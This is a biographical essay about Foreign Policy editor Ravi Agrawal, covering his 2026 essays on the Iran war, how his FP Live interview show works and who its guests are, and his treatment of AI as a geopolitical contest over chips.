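Agrawal wrote *Trump Is Losing the War in Iran* on 30 March 2026, a month into the fighting. He began with the strongest evidence against his headline. The attackers had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, destroyed most of its air force and navy and set back its nuclear programme, and had suffered far less damage themselves. But he judged each side by what it wanted. Iran needed only to survive and disrupt the world economy, and it was doing both. President Donald Trump had seemed to want a new regime in Tehran, an end to Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad, and no Iranian bomb.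 He had achieved none of these, and some 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium remained somewhere in Iran.

The rest of Agrawal's case was economic. Iran had largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's crude oil normally passes, and the benchmark oil price had risen by more than 87 per cent since the start of the year. To hold prices down, Washington lifted oil sanctions on Iran and Russia, which meant the war was enriching America's adversaries. Agrawal conceded that further damage to Iran's forces could still change his assessment.

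By 18 May Agrawal was more certain. In *Iran Could Be Trump’s Greatest Failure* (2026) he added up the losses from other people's reporting. According to US intelligence assessments obtained by The New York Times, Iran still had 70 per cent of its missiles and could use more than 90 per cent of its missile sites along the strait. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States had fired at least half of its Patriot interceptors, which take up to four years to replace. Agrawal concluded that the United States would be "sharply diminished" if it had to defend Taiwan. He also warned of a possible global recession, citing the International Monetary Fund's forecast that growth would fall to 2 per cent the next year if energy supplies did not return to normal.

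The essay is persuasive on the gap between Trump's aims and his results, but less careful about what the war achieved. In March Agrawal had counted the setback to Iran's nuclear programme among the gains, but in May he left it out and wrote only that the goal of preventing a bomb had not been met. He also did not compare the war with any of Trump's other failures, which the word "greatest" seems to require.

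It also fits poorly with his rule about Washington. He described shorter working weeks in Pakistan and the Philippines and a shrinking economy in Qatar. But when he discussed deaths, he gave a figure for Americans, at least 13, and none for Iranians. The last paragraph of the March essay had mentioned thousands killed in Iran and Lebanon.

Trump signed a memorandum of understanding with Iran at Versailles on 17 June. Quillette's *State of Failure* (2026) describes it as a ceasefire rather than a full peace treaty, and reports that Iran's leaders greeted it as a triumph. Agrawal had predicted in March that they would present mere survival that way. Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, went further than Agrawal's "could be", writing in *Trump's Failed War against Iran* that the war was Trump's biggest foreign policy blunder so far and among America's worst in decades.

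## What is FP Live, and how does he use it to cover AI and world politics?

Agrawal published his second Iran essay on 18 May 2026 and made the same argument on FP Live the next day. His commentary was separate from the episode's interview with Rana Mitter, a historian of China, about President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing. Foreign Policy listed a short commentary like this in three of the four podcast episodes it released between 12 May and 5 June 2026. Its notes for the first episodes, in early 2023, don't mention any.

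### How the show works

FP Live is a series of video interviews that anyone can watch live. According to Foreign Policy's help page, *FP Live*, subscribers can also send questions to some of the guests and watch recordings going back several years. The podcast's description still limits live viewing to subscribers, which may be an older rule. The podcast is free, and recent episodes last about 40 minutes.

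The notes to an episode usually recommend some articles, and FP has let listeners open its own pieces through these links without subscribing. Agrawal fears that a strict paywall creates a "closed ecosystem", and these links give non-subscribers some access nearly every week, when a new episode appears. FP's free Iran coverage in March 2026 lasted only 48 hours.

The video show is older than the podcast. On 3 January 2023, Foreign Policy's FP Live page listed dozens of interviews, the earliest from around the middle of 2022. The page gives no launch date, but the listings are consistent with the 2022 start usually given for the show. The podcast began on 3 February 2023 with a trailer and a first episode, in which Agrawal asked two foreign policy specialists, Stephen Wertheim and Nadia Schadlow, to grade President Biden's first two years.

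Apple's podcast directory lists Foreign Policy's show as active from 2015 because FP reused an old feed. Three weeks after the launch, FP told listeners that the feed still contained "episodes from previous FP shows" and explained how to remove them from their phones. FP has since taken the older episodes out, and the feed now starts with the trailer. The 2015 date comes from earlier programmes that Agrawal, then CNN's bureau chief in Delhi, had nothing to do with.

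Agrawal shared hosting duties with colleagues more in FP Live's first year. Amelia Lester took questions with FP's reporters on the war in Ukraine and the American midterm elections. Amy Mackinnon interviewed two experts on Britain under Rishi Sunak, and James Palmer led a discussion of the Chinese Communist Party's congress. Colleagues still stood in for Agrawal after the podcast started, but its description listed him as the weekly host.

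Agrawal told CFR that the show "marries" his two longest-standing employers, the television network and the magazine. At CNN he spent years producing live interviews for other people to conduct, and on FP Live he conducts them himself. Many of the subjects and guests come from the magazine, whose columnists appear often. When the magazine asked 12 experts for its Winter 2023 issue what the war in Ukraine could teach the world, he interviewed two of them, Anne-Marie Slaughter and the retired general David Petraeus. In 2024 he also interviewed Fareed Zakaria, whose CNN programme he had once produced, about Zakaria's book *Age of Revolutions*.

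### Leaders and experts

Agrawal says he questions political leaders and historians differently. With a president or prime minister, he told CFR, "you want to challenge their decisions and speak truth to power". With a historian, he wants to learn how they see an issue so that he and the audience understand it better. When CFR asked whether any guest had surprised him or changed his mind, he named nobody. He said he was less interested in epiphanies than in learning something every day, and that new facts about a country or culture excite him.

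Most of Agrawal's guests are there to explain things, though Foreign Policy has promoted the show as a chance to watch him "grill world leaders and policymakers". Of the 15 *FP Live* episodes Foreign Policy lists for the spring of 2024, only three had a guest who held high office: Dmytro Kuleba, then Ukraine's foreign minister, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the head of the World Trade Organization, and Filippo Grandi, the UN's refugee chief. The other guests were mostly researchers and journalists, and in one episode Lester interviewed Agrawal himself. Officials had been more common in 2022, when guests included the secretary-general of NATO, Pakistan's foreign minister and the American ambassador to the UN.

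Robert Malley is a good test of the two methods because he has appeared in both roles. In late 2022 he was Biden's special envoy for Iran, so he had to answer for his government. Agrawal interviewed him about the stalled nuclear deal, Iran's violent crackdown on protesters and how Washington planned to respond to Tehran's part in Russia's war. In its description of the interview, FP also asked whether Biden was considering a military option if diplomacy failed.

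On 5 June 2026, during talks to open the Strait of Hormuz, Malley returned to the show as a former official. This time Agrawal asked him for advice, which fits Agrawal's account of how he interviews experts. He wanted to know what it would take to end the war and what ways out the United States still had. But Malley also had a record to defend, because he had been a lead negotiator of the 2015 nuclear deal, which Trump abandoned in 2018. Many of the former ambassadors, generals and advisers who appear on the show also have records to defend, and they don't clearly fit Agrawal's division between leaders and experts.

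FP partly made up for this in its reading list for the episode. The list paired "Of Course Trump Bombed Iran", by Malley and Wertheim, with an article by Condoleezza Rice, a Republican former secretary of state, on what the United States had accomplished in Iran. It also paired an FP article arguing that Iran has no right to enrich uranium with another that called zero enrichment a myth.

Agrawal's March 2023 interview with Katherine Tai, Biden's trade representative, looks more like the challenge he described to CFR. Leaders in Asia and Europe were accusing the United States of protectionism over its new subsidies and Biden's calls to "Buy American". Agrawal asked Tai whether these policies created unfair competition. He started with what other countries thought of American policy, whereas an American interviewer might have started with prices or jobs at home. He says he wants to edit the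 magazine from the same perspective.

FP described its interviews with other officials in gentler terms. Pakistan's foreign minister, Bilawal Bhutto Zardari, came on in 2022 to discuss "his plans to set the country on the right course" after floods and political turmoil. Jens Stoltenberg of NATO was to explain how the alliance would support Ukraine. FP writes these descriptions to attract viewers, so they are better evidence of what Agrawal planned to cover than of how hard he pressed his guests.

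Sometimes later guests challenge an official's account. In the autumn of 2022, Wally Adeyemo, the deputy head of the US Treasury, discussed on FP Live whether the American sanctions his department ran against Russia were working. The following February, Agrawal took the question to two outsiders, Agathe Demarais, who had just written *Backfire*, a book on how sanctions can work against American interests, and Nicholas Mulder, who had written a history of sanctions as a weapon. A viewer who saw both episodes would have had some basis for judging the official case.

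The interview with the historian Ramachandra Guha in late 2022 is close to the kind of conversation Agrawal says he enjoys most. He wanted to know how Narendra Modi had gained so much power, why India's opposition parties had crumbled and what a changing India meant for the world. He returned to the first and last of these questions in his 2024 essay, "The New Idea of India". After Modi's party did worse than expected in that year's election, he asked two specialists in Indian politics, Milan Vaishnav and Yamini Aiyar, about the result.

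His rule that a foreign story does not need an American angle has shaped the show more at some times than at others. In the spring of 2024 the show covered gang rule in Haiti, hunger in Gaza and the Mexican election. Two years later the Iran war had shifted its focus back to Washington, and two of the four episodes from May and early June 2026 had Trump's name in the title. Even then, FP featured Ali Hashem, a journalist who had spent six weeks in Tehran and thought life there looked more normal than outsiders might imagine.

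### AI as a contest for power

Agrawal's coverage of AI began with computer chips. In the autumn of 2022, the Biden administration sharply restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making technology to China. Agrawal asked Jon Bateman, a technology policy analyst, what the controls would do and whether other countries would support them. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI a popular subject, came out a few weeks later.

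Chips were still central when FP devoted its Summer 2023 issue to "The Scramble for AI". In the editor's letter, presumably by Agrawal, Foreign Policy argued that the public was paying much less attention to AI's effect on foreign policy than to its effect on jobs, but that this would change. The most capable systems need vast computing power, which depends on the most advanced chips, and a few companies and countries control that market. According to the letter, Taiwan accounts for nearly 90 per cent of high-end chips, which is part of the reason the United States and China cannot settle their dispute over the island. Chips can only be part of the reason, since the dispute began decades before Taiwan made any advanced ones.

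The letter called the issue "an early attempt" to understand how AI was shaping geopolitics. Most of the opinions in the letter are the contributors'. Alondra Nelson, a former science adviser to Biden, argued that the rules of the real world should apply online too. Stanley McChrystal, a retired general, and Anshu Roy, an AI specialist, described software that uses huge amounts of data to predict the outcome of battles. The letter mentioned that their own systems were already in use, so they had a stake in such software. The editor commented only that the question was how to make sure the right people used AI in war planning in the right way.

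Paul Scharre wrote the lead essay. He worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon and later became director of studies at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Agrawal interviewed him for Foreign Policy's *What AI Means for Global Power*, and CNAS reissued the conversation on its podcast on 19 July (CNAS, *Foreign Policy Live*, 2023).

Scharre compared AI with nuclear weapons. Governments have limited the spread of these weapons by controlling the materials needed to build them, and he thought they could limit the spread of powerful AI models by controlling access to the hardware. The comparison works best for training a new model, which takes large numbers of scarce chips. It works less well afterwards, because a finished model is a computer file. People can steal it, and they can also copy it, which they can't do with enriched uranium.

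FP's description of the interview began with who would win the AI race, then turned to mining, trade and sanctions. In the same issue, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that whether America would stay ahead of China might be the wrong question. They wanted policymakers to work out how the United States could make catastrophic AI accidents less likely in its dealings with China. Agrawal's magazine published both views but devoted the lead essay and the interview to the race.

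In August 2023, Agrawal switched roles on FP Live and answered questions from subscribers and listeners about the Chinese economy, Biden's relationship with Modi and the book on his bedside table. Some asked whether generative AI and deepfakes, which are convincing fake images or recordings of real people, would be a significant risk for democracies. Foreign Policy's summary of the episode includes the question but not his answer, which is in the video. He had publicly expressed worry about false news in India five years earlier, but that doesn't show how dangerous he thought deepfakes were in 2023 or what he thinks now.

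Agrawal returned to AI in April 2025 in an interview with Jared Cohen, president of global affairs at Goldman Sachs. According to Foreign Policy's *The Geopolitics of AI*, they discussed the risks and benefits of the growing AI market and the role of "geopolitical swing states". Cohen uses this term for countries that have enough money, resources or industry to matter in the rivalry between Washington and Beijing but are not firmly committed to either. They recorded the interview just before Trump suspended his new tariffs for 90 days, so the trade policy they had in mind changed almost immediately.

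The episode was part of a series "brought to you by the Goldman Sachs Global Institute", the bank's research arm on geopolitics and technology, which Cohen helped to lead. FP disclosed this in the notes. The arrangement is still awkward for Agrawal, who challenges leaders and learns from experts, because an expert whose employer is paying for the series needs some challenging too. Two of the four articles FP recommended with the episode were by Cohen, and the titles of the other two give no sign of criticism. The list for Malley's 2026 episode was more mixed, with his own article alongside some that took the opposite view.

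Agrawal does not appear to have taken a public position on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, or on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The warning about accidents in the 2023 issue came from Cuéllar and Sheehan. FP called the need for safeguards "ever more pressing" in its publicity for the Cohen interview, but did not specify which safeguards Agrawal would support.

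His long 2026 interviews about his own work add little about AI. He told CFR that misinformation and disinformation were a growing threat to journalism and made FP more determined to check its work rigorously, but he did not mention AI. In August he told CJR that "trusting your sources is harder than it has ever been", but he was talking about governments, which he said now break rules with impunity more often than they once did. His remedy was to find more varied sources and test what each one claims.
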